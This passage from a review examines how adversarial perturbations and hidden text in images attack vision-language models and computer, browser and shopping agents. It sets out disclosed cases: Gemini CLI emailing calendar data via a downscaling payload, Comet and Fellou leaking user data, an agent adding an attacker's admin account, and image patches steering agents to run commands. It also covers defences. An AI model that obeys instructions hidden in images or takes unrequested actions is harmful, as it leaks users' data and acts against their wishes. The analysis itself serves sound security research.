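Medicine packaging was similarly difficult to attack, and the researchers had to raise the perturbation budget to 32/255, four times their usual limit, to make models misread a labelled box. Five models then described an acne medicine that causes birth defects as safe in pregnancy, each in all five attempts, but Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the medicine and gave a correct warning. Even at this budget, models often mentioned the original text.

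This matters for delivery channels because text in an image competes with the perturbation to influence the model. If a screenshot or compression weakens the perturbation but leaves the text legible, the model may go back to reading the words correctly. A photograph without text lacks that cue. The researchers didn't test this, but it follows from how compression affects letters and fine patterns.

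### What happened on X, and the claim about screenshots

The examples from X are the paper's best evidence about a real delivery channel. Grok misread perturbed pictures of mushrooms, pufferfish, shoes and news articles on X, so some perturbations survived whatever processing X applies between a user's post and Grok's input.

The number of perturbed images that survive posting on X is unknown. The success rates in the table above are for Grok 4.2, which Zhang and colleagues distinguish from the Grok that answers on X. For Grok on X, they present individual examples without reporting how many attempts failed. They also don't report what X did to the files. X may have compressed the images heavily or barely changed them, and Grok may receive the copy that users see or something closer to the original upload. Without these details, a defender can't tell from the successes on X how much processing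 the perturbation withstood.

The average rate matters less to an attacker because, as the researchers point out, anyone can try several versions on a private account and publish the one that works. Each trial goes through the platform's processing, so the attacker can pick a version that survives it without knowing how it works.

All the results on commercial models include one step of the channel, the model's own preprocessing. If a service shrank the images before passing them to the model, the success rates already reflect that. The researchers also varied the images during preparation to improve transfer. This may have made the perturbations sturdier too, as it seems to have done for the strongest attack that Mavali and colleagues tested on AI-image detectors.

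In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues write that their adversarial images remain effective under common forms of degradation. They say, for example, that a screenshot of any adversarial image in the paper is enough to mislead reverse image search, which finds pictures similar to the one a user submits. They give no success rate for screenshots and don't list the other forms of degradation.

In the published example of reverse image search, Google returned results about Elon Musk for a perturbed photograph of Donald Trump and results about Trump for the original. This shows the effect of the perturbation, but not the separate effect of taking a screenshot. Measuring that would require submitting many perturbed images both directly and as screenshots. Neither the May 2026 preprint nor the authors' own copy includes this kind of comparison for screenshots or any other channel.

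The news-article tests involve screenshots, but they don't test whether a perturbation survives being screenshotted. The researchers captured the page first and perturbed the capture afterwards.

The claim may still be right. When the researchers started from random noise instead of a photograph, the resulting image contained a figure that people could recognise as the intended person, along with fragments of words. They take this as a sign that the attack works at the level of concepts. Broad shapes like these should survive compression and shrinking better than a pattern that changes from pixel to pixel. But the models that identified the perturbed portrait did so by its high-frequency noise, which a JPEG encoder discards first. If the attack depends on both the shapes and the noise, a screenshot would weaken it, and the size of the effect would have to be measured.

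Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to xAI through its public channel for security reports on 3 February 2026 and offered to wait two months before publishing, but received no response. The published examples therefore describe Grok and X as they were in early 2026, and the researchers could not say whether xAI had changed anything.

### Perturbations that protect photographs

The best source of measurements on how such perturbations survive handling is *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which perturbs people's photographs defensively, to stop others from altering them with AI. Commercial image editors check an uploaded picture against their content rules before editing it. *MIRAGE* causes this check to misclassify a harmless photograph as forbidden, so the editor refuses any edit the user requests.

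The protection is useful only if it still works on copies taken from a social network, which may be compressed versions, cropped previews or screenshots. The researchers tested this with 48 photographs of people, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and three commercial editors (OpenAI's GPT-Image, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok). All three editors refused all 48 pictures before any processing, so each figure below is also the survival rate.

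| Simulated handling | GPT-Image | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression at quality 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shrinking to half size | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Screenshot | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Photograph of a screen | 91.7% | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Social-media preview crop | 73.0% | 77.0% | 75.0% |

The preview crop on GPT-Image has the lowest figure, reported as about 72% in the paper's text and 73.0% in its table. Both fit 35 refusals out of 48, or 72.9%. The screenshot is a separate test from the preview crop, and it has a perfect score on all three editors.

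With 48 pictures, the margin of error on the worst case is about ±13 points. A perfect score is also uncertain, because an editor with a true refusal rate of 93% could refuse all 48 by luck.

The good compression results are not very surprising at 16/255. The checkerboard from the first section would need a strength of 8 brightness levels to survive at quality 50, and this budget allows 16. Nasery and colleagues also prepared the images with cropping, resizing, blur and JPEG compression in mind, so the results are for channel-aware images.

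They did not repeat the handling test at a smaller perturbation budget, where it would have been more informative. Without any handling, the editors refused 75% to 90% of the perturbed images at 8/255 and 17% to 50% at 4/255. When an image only just triggers a refusal, a slight weakening of the perturbation in the channel could be enough for the editor to accept it. The perfect scores at 16/255 may hide such weakening.

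The 48 portrait photographs were also favourable cases. In the main test, which added 100 more varied pictures, refusal rates were 100% on GPT-Image, 88.5% on Gemini and 94.0% on Grok. If the portraits had a 100% refusal rate there as well, the rate for the other 100 pictures must have been about 83% on Gemini and 91% on Grok, even before any further processing.

The screenshot result deserves particular caution because the screenshot was simulated. The researchers resized each picture so that its long side measured 1080 pixels, blurred it slightly and saved it as a JPEG at quality 75. The test pictures were at most 1024 pixels on a side, so this process made them slightly larger, whereas a real screenshot of a social-media page may capture a picture at a few hundred pixels across. A separate test at half size covers part of that difference, but it did not combine the shrinking with blur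 and compression. The researchers also simulated the photograph of a screen, using noise, blur, rotation and added brightness instead of a real camera.

These figures also cannot replace the missing measurement on Zhang and colleagues' images. *MIRAGE* needs only a refusal, and Nasery and colleagues argue that companies set their filters to refuse too often rather than too rarely. Making a model name one chosen person out of many is harder, and the channel leaves less room for error. Nasery and colleagues also acknowledge that *MIRAGE* does not hold up against people with more technical resources who set out to defeat it.

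Commercial systems can change during a study. Nasery and colleagues saw their success rate against Grok fluctuate considerably between early and mid-June 2026, and they reran all their experiments on 10 June for the final numbers. A test comparing an image before and after a real upload would need to submit both versions close together in time, because an unannounced change to the model could otherwise look like an effect of the channel.

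## Hidden text in images given to commercial assistants and AI browsers

Written instructions avoid the transfer problem that limits perturbations, but the attacker has to hide them from people. Two disclosures in 2025 showed ways to do this in commercial products. In the first, the text became readable only when the service shrank the uploaded image. In the second, the image contained text too faint for a user to notice.

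### Text that appears when a service shrinks the image

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes images that look harmless at full size but show readable instructions after downscaling. The main demonstration used Gemini CLI, a Google command-line assistant, connected to Zapier, a service that lets software operate a user's other apps. After the user uploaded the image, the model followed the instructions in the downscaled copy and used Zapier to email the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker. Gemini CLI showed no preview of the image and did not ask for confirmation.

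The researchers also made hidden instructions work on these products:

- Vertex AI Studio, Google's workbench for developers, running a Gemini model
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, which they reached through a separate command-line tool
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

They write that the weakness extends far beyond this list, but name no other products and give no success rates. Vertex AI Studio was a particularly bad case because it displayed the full-size image while the model received the smaller one, so even a careful user would not have seen what the model received.

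The calendar theft depended on Zapier's default configuration for Gemini CLI, which marks its tools as trusted so that they run without asking the user. Google acknowledged the findings but said they were not a vulnerability in its own default configuration, according to *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, the investor service AllMind AI's summary of a press report. Both descriptions can be true, since a user who accepts Zapier's defaults overrides Google's. But Google's answer covers only the theft, not the delivery of the hidden text, which reached the model whatever the setting.

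### Why this payload needs the channel

Shrinking a picture means describing it with fewer samples. To capture a repeating pattern, software needs more than two samples per repeat. When the samples are too far apart, a coarser pattern that was never in the picture replaces the original, which is called aliasing.

Suppose dark stripes repeat every 10 pixels and the software keeps every ninth pixel. The first sample falls at the start of a stripe, the second falls one pixel short of the next stripe's start, and the third falls two pixels short of the one after that. The pattern repeats every ten samples, so the small image shows one broad stripe where the original had nine. The same effect makes a wheel on film seem to turn slowly backwards.

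Software can largely prevent aliasing by averaging all the pixels it merges, but common resizing methods don't always do this. Bicubic interpolation, for example, calculates each new pixel from 16 old ones. If an image shrinks to an eighth of its width and height, each new pixel replaces 64 old ones, and a version of the method that still reads only 16 ignores the other 48. A person looking at the original sees all 64, so the model can receive a quite different picture from the one the person sees.

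This makes survival the wrong measure for such a payload. The success rate on the untouched file should be close to zero because the model can't read the text either, so the attack fails if the service passes the image on at full size. A filter that scans only the uploaded file may also miss the text, just as it could miss the images that fooled a classifier only after Facebook had processed them.

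### How small the image has to be

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) later measured this for another kind of image that reveals text when it shrinks, in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They showed 300 images to four commercial models at 512×512 pixels and again at smaller sizes, and asked each model to describe the image and report any text. An attempt counted as a success only if the model missed the instruction at 512 pixels and reported it at the smaller size.

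The average success rate was 58.75% at 64×64 pixels. It fell to 17.68% at 128×128, 6.85% at 224×224 and 5.60% at 336×336. Ordinary preprocessing rarely shrinks a picture that far. OpenAI's "low" detail setting reduces a large image to 512×512, the size at which the test required these models to miss the text. A thumbnail in an agent's screenshot could be as small as 64 pixels, but Zhao and colleagues describe that size as a stress test and don't assume that deployed models use it.

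The models also only had to report the text, not follow it. When the images were on web pages, Gemini 3 Flash noticed the instructions in 67.67% of cases, compared with 37.33% in the baseline condition, and GPT-4o noticed them in 30.33%, compared with 12.67%. The rate of harmful actions rose much less, from 2.33% to 4.00% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 1.67% to 3.67% for GPT-4o. With 300 cases per agent, those increases are five and six cases, and either could be due to chance.

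### Faint text in a Comet screenshot

Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask its assistant about it. In October 2025, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib of the rival browser company Brave, showed that the assistant could pick up instructions from text that was nearly the same colour as its background in an image on the page. Comet passed the text to its language model without separating it from the user's question, and the model followed the instructions using the browser's tools.

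The programmer Simon Willison described the demonstration in a post with the same title. According to Willison, after the user asked who the author was, Comet followed the hidden instructions to find the email address on the user's Perplexity account and include that address in a request to an outside site.

Chaikin and Sahib could not tell how Comet extracted the words, because its code is not public. Comet may have used optical character recognition (OCR), software that extracts text from images, before the language model was involved. They don't report how many attempts failed. Their demonstration shows that faint text can survive a browser's page rendering and a screenshot.

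The same post describes a flaw in another AI browser, Fellou, which resisted hidden instructions to some extent but treated the visible text of a web page as trusted input. A user only had to ask Fellou to go to a page for it to send the page's content to the language model along with the request. In the demonstration, the page's instructions made Fellou open the user's Gmail account and send private data from it to the attacker. The payload was ordinary page text, so no delivery channel for images could have prevented this.

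Brave reported Fellou's flaw on 20 August 2025 and the Comet flaw to Perplexity on 1 October. It gave Perplexity notice of publication the next day and published details of both flaws on 21 October. The post records no reply from either company and no fix. Brave had a commercial interest in the subject, since it competes with both browsers and was preparing its own AI browsing features, but the demonstrations are specific enough for others to check.

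### DeepKeep's report on near-invisible text

In July 2026, DeepKeep, a company that sells AI security products, announced InkJect, which it called a new class of vulnerability. In the attack described in the announcement, as printed in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026), an attacker places an image in a public code repository. A developer then asks a model to build something using that repository, and the model processes the image as part of the job. In one test, the developer wanted a simple information page, and the model also added a login system with an administrator account for the attacker.

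DeepKeep tested white or almost white text on a white background, and text skewed or distorted so that OCR filters could not read it but the models could. The tests covered GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. DeepKeep says these models would have refused the same instructions if given as plain text, and that it informed OpenAI and Anthropic.

The two published accounts differ on how well the hidden instructions worked. *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report based on DeepKeep's blog post, says that all four models followed them in both variants. The announcement says that success rates varied between models but gives no figures. Both accounts would be true if every model complied at least once, but that is a much weaker result than the headline suggests.

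Other tests suggest the rates could be low. In prompt-injection tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 only 0.5% of the time. At that rate, a tester who tried 200 attacks would still expect about one success. Hidden images could also work much better than Gray Swan's attacks, as DeepKeep argues, but nobody can tell without knowing the number of attempts.

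DeepKeep's claim of novelty is also doubtful, because Brave had described near-invisible text in images nine months earlier. DeepKeep adds a setting in which an agent collects the image from a repository without anyone looking at it, and the finding that models can read text that OCR filters miss. That finding is plausible, but filters differ, and Comet may itself have used OCR to extract Brave's faint text.

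### What has changed since the disclosures

There is little public evidence of fixes. Willison noted that Brave's post left it unclear whether either company had fixed its browser. Google's response to Trail of Bits suggests that it saw little to fix in Gemini CLI's default configuration. The accounts of DeepKeep's work mention no response from OpenAI or Anthropic.

AI browsers from several companies remained vulnerable in August 2026. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes a presentation by Zenity Labs researchers at the Black Hat USA security conference. They showed that attackers could take over AI browsers from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, sometimes without the user clicking anything. The entry covers prompt injection in general,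 so it doesn't establish whether Comet's screenshot flaw still exists.

Some models have become harder to manipulate. Gray Swan reports that Gemini 3 Pro resisted prompt injection much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was one of the most capable models at the time of its tests and also the most vulnerable. Greater resistance would reduce the harm from hidden text even if a service still shrank images in the same way, because the model would be less likely to follow what it read. The user and the model would still see different things, however.

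### What each payload would tolerate

Each disclosure demonstrated a payload on a route where it worked. None sent the same image through a social network first or compared compression levels, so much of the table is inferred from how the channels work.

| Payload | Earlier resize by another platform | Recompression | Different resampling method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text revealed by aliasing | Probably fatal (inference) | Harmful before shrinking, much less so after it (inference) | Often fatal (reported, without success rates) |
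| Text revealed at thumbnail size | Moderate shrinking probably tolerable (inference) | Little effect at JPEG quality 75 (tested) | Little effect (tested) |
| Faint text | Tolerable until strokes become too thin or pale (inference) | Tolerable for larger letters (inference) | Probably little effect (inference) |

Text that depends on aliasing is the most fragile. Trail of Bits had to identify each product's resizing method before attacking it, because each of the three common methods requires a different image, and software libraries implement the same method differently. An image that works on one service may therefore reveal no text on another.

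*Chameleon* (2025) provides a rough measure of this sensitivity. Across varying scaling factors, fixed images succeeded 32.1% of the time on average, compared with 84.5% for an attack that adjusted its images based on the target model's responses. The fixed images may have done badly because the scaling didn't suit them, but feedback can also improve an attack in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of scaling alone.

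An earlier resize would probably ruin the aliasing payload. It could blend the pixels the later resize depends on, or make the text appear too early, where a person might notice it. It could also make the later resize, which triggers the payload, unnecessary. If Facebook reduces a picture to 720 pixels wide, as Dell'Anna and colleagues observed, the assistant may not need to shrink it again. A square picture of that size is well within OpenAI's limit for its "high" setting.

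Recompression matters mainly before the image is downscaled, because it changes the individual pixel values that downscaling uses. Downscaling reveals the hidden text as ordinary letters, which JPEG preserves fairly well.

Zhao and colleagues' images, by contrast, evidently don't rely on aliasing. In a separate test on the open model Qwen2.5-VL, the attack succeeded on 68% of 100 images with no defence and on 67% after resampling by area averaging, which should suppress aliasing. It succeeded on 69% after JPEG compression at quality 75 followed by the same resampling, and on 67% after a blur. This is probably because the text consists of broad shapes, which the surrounding texture obscures until the image becomes very small. A service that chose its resizing method to prevent aliasing would still be exposed to these images.

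Faint text doesn't depend on a particular resizing method, and it can survive more compression than one might expect. If the two sides of the letter edge from the first section differed by only 2 brightness levels instead of 80, the edge's slowest wave would have a strength of about 7.2. Dividing that by the rounding step of 11 gives 0.66, which the encoder rounds to 1, so the edge would survive as a soft slope. The fine checkerboard needed a strength of 8 levels to survive the same compression. If the edge's two sides differed by only one level, it would vanish.

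This calculation assumes a stroke that fills half of an 8×8 block. Smaller letters contain finer detail and would lose more. Shrinking the image also makes thin strokes paler. If software averages a one-pixel line with a blank pixel beside it, the contrast falls by half. Even if a trace of the letters remains in the file, a model may not be able to read them. Neither Brave nor DeepKeep published tests that would show where reading fails.

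DeepKeep's setting is unusually favourable to the attacker because a code repository normally stores and returns an image file unchanged. Only the agent's software and the model's preprocessing can then alter the hidden text. The results may not hold for images that arrive through a social network or a messaging app.

### Showing users what the model sees

Trail of Bits recommends that services stop downscaling images and limit the dimensions of uploads instead. This prevents hidden text from appearing when an image is shrunk, but it means rejecting some large pictures. Trail of Bits advises against simply looking for the safest resizing method, since attacks are not limited to the three common methods.

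If a service does transform an image, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user the version that the model receives, even in command-line tools and programming interfaces. This preview should expose an aliasing payload because the transformation makes the hidden text readable. The abstract of *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk on the same research, makes a similar recommendation. It also warns that other processing steps can reveal hidden instructions, including dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

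A preview is much less useful against faint text, which is as hard to see in the model's copy as in the original. Comet's user took the screenshot and so had, in effect, already seen a preview. In DeepKeep's scenario, the agent retrieves the image on its own and the developer may never open it. Previews also work only if people look at them, which is unrealistic for software that processes hundreds of images an hour.

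Zhao and colleagues tested an automatic check that compares the full-size image with nine smaller versions and rejects it if text appears consistently in the smaller versions but not in the full-size one. On 70 adversarial images, the check reduced attack success from 61.4% to 24.3%. When the attacker had one round to adapt to the check, it still reduced success from 42.5% to 15.0% on 40 images. The check rejected none of 70 clean images, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%.

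The absolute figures depend on how much of the hidden text a model has to recover. Under a stricter rule that required an exact match, the 61.4% fell to 15.7%, and the check reduced that to 5.7%. The check has to examine ten views of every image, and Zhao and colleagues didn't measure the delay. Because it looks for differences between sizes, it would probably miss faint text that a model can read at full size.

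### Limiting what hidden text can do

Requiring confirmation for sensitive actions works regardless of how the text was hidden. Trail of Bits argues that text in an image should never start a sensitive action without the user's explicit approval, and considers such system design a stronger defence than any change to image handling. In the Gemini CLI demonstration, a prompt asking whether to email calendar data to an unfamiliar address would have given the user a chance to stop the email.

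In a related recommendation, Chaikin and Sahib want browsers to keep AI browsing separate from ordinary browsing, and to start actions such as opening websites or reading email only when the user explicitly asks for them. Comet's user had asked a question about a picture, and Fellou's had asked to visit one page, so neither had requested the actions that followed. But software outside the model has to enforce the rule, because the model had treated the attacker's instructions as the user's.

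The Black Hat Europe talk abstract mentions a stricter design, the action-selector pattern, in which the model can only choose from a fixed list of permitted actions. This limits the damage but removes much of the agent's flexibility.

The attack in DeepKeep's test is harder to stop this way. The developer had authorised the model to write code for a website, and the unwanted login system was also code for that website. A confirmation prompt for each file change might look routine. The developer would have to review the finished code to notice an administrator account that nobody had requested.

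## Image patches captured in a computer agent's screenshots

Faint text in a screenshot works as an attack because the model can read it. A perturbation contains no readable text, but an attacker who can inspect a model's parameters can try to design one that makes the model write a chosen command whenever the altered picture is on the screen. If that model is operating a computer, the agent's software may then run the command.

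*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) tests malicious image patches (MIPs) captured in the screenshots of agents that operate Windows. A MIP is a perturbed area of the screen that could arrive in a desktop wallpaper or a picture on social media. The user asks the agent for something ordinary, such as a half-hour timer, and never has to send the picture to the model.

### From the picture to the command

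Before the agent captures it, the picture may go through the recompression and scaling described earlier, and an icon or window may cover part of it.

The agent then takes a screenshot, which measured 3239×2159 pixels in this study, and passes it to a screen parser, software that finds the buttons, icons and text. The parser draws numbered boxes on the screenshot and writes a list describing each element. It found 18 elements on the test desktop and 62 on the social-media page. A box drawn across the patch would change its pixels, and a different list changes the text the model reads with the screenshot, which can matter even if the patch is untouched.

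Next, the software resizes the screenshot to fit the model's input, and this resizing blends neighbouring pixels. The model replies with some reasoning and a short program, which the agent's software runs.

This attack is harder than fooling a classifier because, in the last step, the model has to write a whole program correctly. The two programs in the test were 33 and 52 tokens long (a token is a word or a fragment of one). If the model picks each token correctly 99.5% of the time, it completes the longer program in about 77% of attempts. If a channel weakens the perturbation so that each token is right only 95% of the time, that figure falls to 7%.

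### How the test worked

The researchers used Windows Agent Arena, Microsoft's test environment for such agents, and had white-box access to the models they attacked, which came from the open vision-language family Llama 3.2. One target program opens a pornographic website, and the other fills the computer's memory. An attempt succeeded only if the model's output matched the intended program exactly, so the success rates measure the model's outputs, not their effect on the computer.

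The perturbation budget was 25/255. On the wallpaper, the researchers faded the perturbation towards the corners of the patch to make it less visible, which reduced the limit to about 3/255 on average. They say the patch filled about one-seventh of the screenshot, which is right for the wallpaper, but the dimensions they give for the social-media picture work out closer to one-ninth.

In each setting, the patches were prepared with 12 tasks and 12 screens, then tested on 12 others of each. There were thousands of trials but only nine patches, all based on one wallpaper and one post from the social network Bluesky. The results are therefore good evidence of how those patches behaved on different screens, but little evidence of whether other pictures would work as well.

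### One screen or many

The table gives success rates at two sampling temperatures. At 0, the model always picks the most likely next token, while at 1.0 it picks at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Each range covers the patches tested under that condition.

| Patch prepared on | Tested on | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task and screen | The same task and screen | 100% | 100% |
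| One task and screen | New tasks, same screen | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| One task and screen | Same task, new screens | 0% | 0% |
| Many tasks and screens | New tasks and new screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| Many tasks and screens | The same, with an unfamiliar parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| Many tasks and screens | New social-media screens, after earlier steps | 42–67% | 38–45% |
| Three models at once | A fourth model | 0% | 0% |

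A patch prepared on a single screen never worked on a new one, even though its pixels were unchanged. The model processes the whole screenshot together, so changes in the icons or posts around the patch were enough to stop it from working. A change of layout can therefore defeat an attack as thoroughly as compression can.

Preparing the patch on many screens mostly solved this problem. The success rate on unseen screens was 100% at a temperature of 0 and between 75% and 90% at a temperature of 1.0.

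The parser test changed the boxes on the screenshot and the accompanying list, but not the picture. At temperature 0, the success rates of three of the four patches fell to between 40% and 62%, while the fourth still succeeded 98% of the time. The researchers don't explain why the fourth patch remained so effective.

In another test, the agent started from an empty desktop and had to navigate to Bluesky itself to summarise the latest posts. This took between one and ten steps, and the model's input then included a record of them. Success on unseen screens at temperature 0 fell from 100% to 67% for one program and 42% for the other. The paper describes the patches as robust to earlier steps, which seems generous given these drops. At temperature 1.0, the agent failed to reach the site in four of five runs, so the figures at that temperature are probably based on very little data.

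### When the patch moves

The new screens in these tests were fairly similar to the old ones. Icons moved around the desktop but never covered the patch. The other posts in the feed changed, but the post with the patch always came first, which isn't guaranteed in a real feed.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, tested adversarial images whose position and surroundings both vary. They built imitations of six websites, including Amazon and the Chinese social network RedNote, and rebuilt the attack of Aichberger and colleagues for four open models. The rebuilt attack succeeded in 5.8% to 11.1% of cases, depending on the model. Zhang and Li's own attack, designed for changing layouts, succeeded in 16.6% to 50.1%.

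The comparison favours the newer attack because it trained on a large supply of simulated pages, while the rebuilt one had 12 handmade screens per picture. When Zhang and colleagues restricted their attack to 100 collected screenshots, its success rate fell from 32.6% to 16.7% on one model and from 50.1% to 34.0% on another. Much of the protection from a changing layout seems to depend on how many layouts the attacker has prepared for.

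Without such preparation, a patch can fail when its position changes. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a patch prepared for one fixed place on a web page. The patch produced the intended text in 11 of 12 attempts there, and in none of 96 attempts across eight surrounding positions.

### What happened on a real web page

*AgentHijack* also comes closer to a real delivery channel. The researchers published patches on GitHub Pages, which hosts simple websites, and on a local copy of a Chinese developers' site. Five open agents visited the pages in a browser and took their own screenshots. The attacker had white-box access to each model, and the perturbation budget was about 32/255.

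Across 600 cases, the model produced the target text in 84.5%, the agent's software accepted the output as the intended action in 47.0%, and the command had its intended effect on the computer in 20.3%. The UI-TARS agent produced the text every time but never carried out the attack, while an agent based on the small model Qwen3.5-4B carried it out in 55.8% of cases.

Liu and colleagues attribute part of the loss to page rendering, cropping, compression and small layout changes. But agents also wrote malformed commands, kept inspecting the page instead of acting, or clicked in the wrong place. The study doesn't separate these causes, so the drop from 84.5% to 20.3% doesn't measure what the channel did to the image. Still, the drop is a good reason to distinguish text that a model writes, which Aichberger and colleagues counted, from a compromised computer.

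GitHub Pages also probably served the patch unchanged, without the recompression that a social network would have applied.

### Recompression remains unmeasured

Aichberger and colleagues put their patches directly on the screenshots. Neither the paper nor its appendices describe an upload to Bluesky or report a compression test. The paper mentions recompression only as a possible defence, along with cropping and blur, and warns that it might also make agents less accurate.

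Scientific American's *The New Frontier of AI Hacking*, based on interviews with the researchers, nevertheless reports that the hidden command "survived resizing and compression". The paper covers resizing, since every test included the agent's own resizing step. No published figures support the compression claim, which may come from an unpublished experiment or a misunderstanding.

The closest measurements come from a different attack on agents. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) perturbed a product picture so that an agent would choose that product out of five. A perturbation of up to 8/255 raised the rate at which the four open models chose the product from about 20%, the rate expected by chance, to between 75% and 98%.

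JPEG compression at quality 90 cut this to between 25% and 32%. After subtracting each model's rate on untouched pictures, only about 5% to 20% of the effect remained. Quality 90 is mild compression, close to the 92 at which Facebook saved most pictures in the 2023 test. At quality 75, the results were close to chance on three of the four models.

These losses are larger than the perturbation's size would suggest. At quality 90, the checkerboard from the first section survives at a strength of 2 levels, and this perturbation could reach 8 levels, so some of the pattern presumably remained after compression but no longer steered the model.

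The larger budget of Aichberger and colleagues therefore does not guarantee that their patches would survive an upload. Zhang and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to 32/255, and random noise of up to 8/255 still reduced their success on RedNote from 60.8% to 11.8% on one model and from 26.4% to 1.1% on another. They doubt that websites would accept such noise, because it visibly spoils photographs, but they present their own perturbations, which can be four times as large, as imperceptible.

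The wallpaper patch has an even tighter limit, averaging about 3/255. But it may have less compression to survive, because a wallpaper downloaded from an ordinary website may arrive unchanged.

These tests don't rule out a patch that survives a social network. Seip and Hein raised the success rate after JPEG compression at quality 75 from 22.6% to 41.3% by preparing their pictures for it. That is still less than half the four models' average of about 87% before compression. The result also comes from a single experiment on choosing a product, a task that doesn't require the model to write an exact program.

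### Unfamiliar models and commercial agents

Aichberger and colleagues made one patch that worked on three Llama models, with success rates above 90% on unseen screens. The patch failed every time on a fourth model, the 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 without instruction training, even though one of the three was the instruction-trained version of the same size.

Other attacks have transferred better between related models. In the product test, success rates on three models that other developers had adapted from the attacked ones stayed within 2.6 percentage points of those on the originals. On a fourth adapted model, they fell by 37 to 46 points. Zhang and colleagues found moderate transfer between models descended from Qwen2-VL and none to or from the unrelated LLaVA. Companies build agents on open models, so a company that has only lightly adapted such a model may keep its weakness,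 even if it never publishes its own version.

There is much less evidence that these attacks work on closed commercial models. Seip and Hein tested their adversarial images on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano, and the results were within a few points of those for unmodified images. Both are small models, so the companies' best models might respond differently.

Commercial agents have been tested more with readable content. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tested handwritten prompt injections on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 during browser tasks. None of 140 attempts on multi-step tasks succeeded, so the true success rate is below about 2.6% with 95% confidence. But when the same models worked as coding agents, some handwritten attacks succeeded in 79% to 100% of cases.

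Saban also repeated an earlier test of instructions visible in screenshots. The agents attempted the harmful action in one of 30 cases when the instructions appeared in pop-ups, and in five of 20 when they were part of the page's content. The test site's login pages stopped most of those five attempts. But these attacks all used words, and an agent that has learned to ignore suspicious instructions may still be vulnerable to a perturbation.

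Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, among others, found that commercial models can misread a perturbed picture, and *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) drew Claude Sonnet 4.6's clicks to visible decoy icons. Neither these results nor any of the 2026 studies discussed here demonstrate a perturbation that makes a commercial agent write a command of the attacker's choice. Newer models have since replaced several of the models those studies tested.

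### Checking the command instead of the picture

Aichberger and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't depend on the channel. A separate checker would see the user's request and the agent's next action, but not the screenshot, so the patch could not influence it.

Zhang and colleagues tested a checker of this kind, using another language model. With one agent on one website, it reduced attack success only from 43.8% to 36.4%, and it also blocked some legitimate actions. Their attack sent the agent to an unwanted website, which can look like a normal step in a browsing task. They didn't test commands that fill the computer's memory, which should be easier to recognise when the user has asked for a timer.

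### Would one success in a million matter?

Aichberger and colleagues accept that their attack needs the right model and an agent that captures the picture, but argue that it could still be serious at scale. If agents become as popular as chatbots, with hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would compromise hundreds of computers.

The arithmetic is right, and a small average can hide a high risk for some users. Suppose that there are 300 million agents. One in 1,000 runs the model for which the attacker prepared the patch, one in 100 of those captures the picture, and the attack works on one in ten of those:

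300,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 300

That is one success per million agents. Yet for somebody whose agent runs the right model and captures the picture, the risk is 10%.

Repeated exposure could raise it further, because an agent takes a new screenshot at almost every step. If each screenshot carried an independent 2% risk, the total risk over 50 screenshots would be about 64%. But real screenshots are not independent. If the layout defeats the patch in one screenshot, the patch will probably fail in the next screenshot of the same screen too.

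The argument is weak because one in a million is meant as a pessimistic estimate, but the true rate could be zero. If a social network's compression destroys the payload, the attack fails for everyone who receives that copy rather than for a random fraction of them, even if there are 300 million users. Likewise, if the patch doesn't work on a particular model, it fails for everyone whose agent runs that model. The argument from scale needs evidence that the patch sometimes works after a real upload, and there is none for this attack.

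Scientific American also reported in 2025 that there were no known cases of this attack outside experiments. Few people were using such agents at the time, so this is only weak evidence about future risk.

Aichberger and colleagues also describe a possible worm, in which a hijacked agent reposts the picture for other agents to capture, but they leave a systematic study of it to later work. A worm needs a much higher success rate than scattered attacks do, because each compromised agent has to compromise more than one other on average. With the figures above, if 1,000 agents captured each repost, one of them would run the right model, and the attack would have a 10% chance of working on it. Each compromise would lead to an average of 0.1 new ones, and the spread would soon stop. It could continue in a community where most people used the same agent, if the picture survived each new upload.

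## Product images on web pages read by shopping agents

A dishonest seller only needs a shopping agent to choose the seller's listing over a better one, not to run a malicious program. The agent's click looks like ordinary shopping, and the seller already controls part of the page because shopping sites let sellers supply their own pictures.

### Early attacks worked best through captions

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents 200 tasks built on VisualWebArena, a set of imitation websites for testing web agents. The attacker could perturb one image, which made up less than 5% of the page's pixels. An attack succeeded only if the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as adding a particular item to the cart or reporting a false price.

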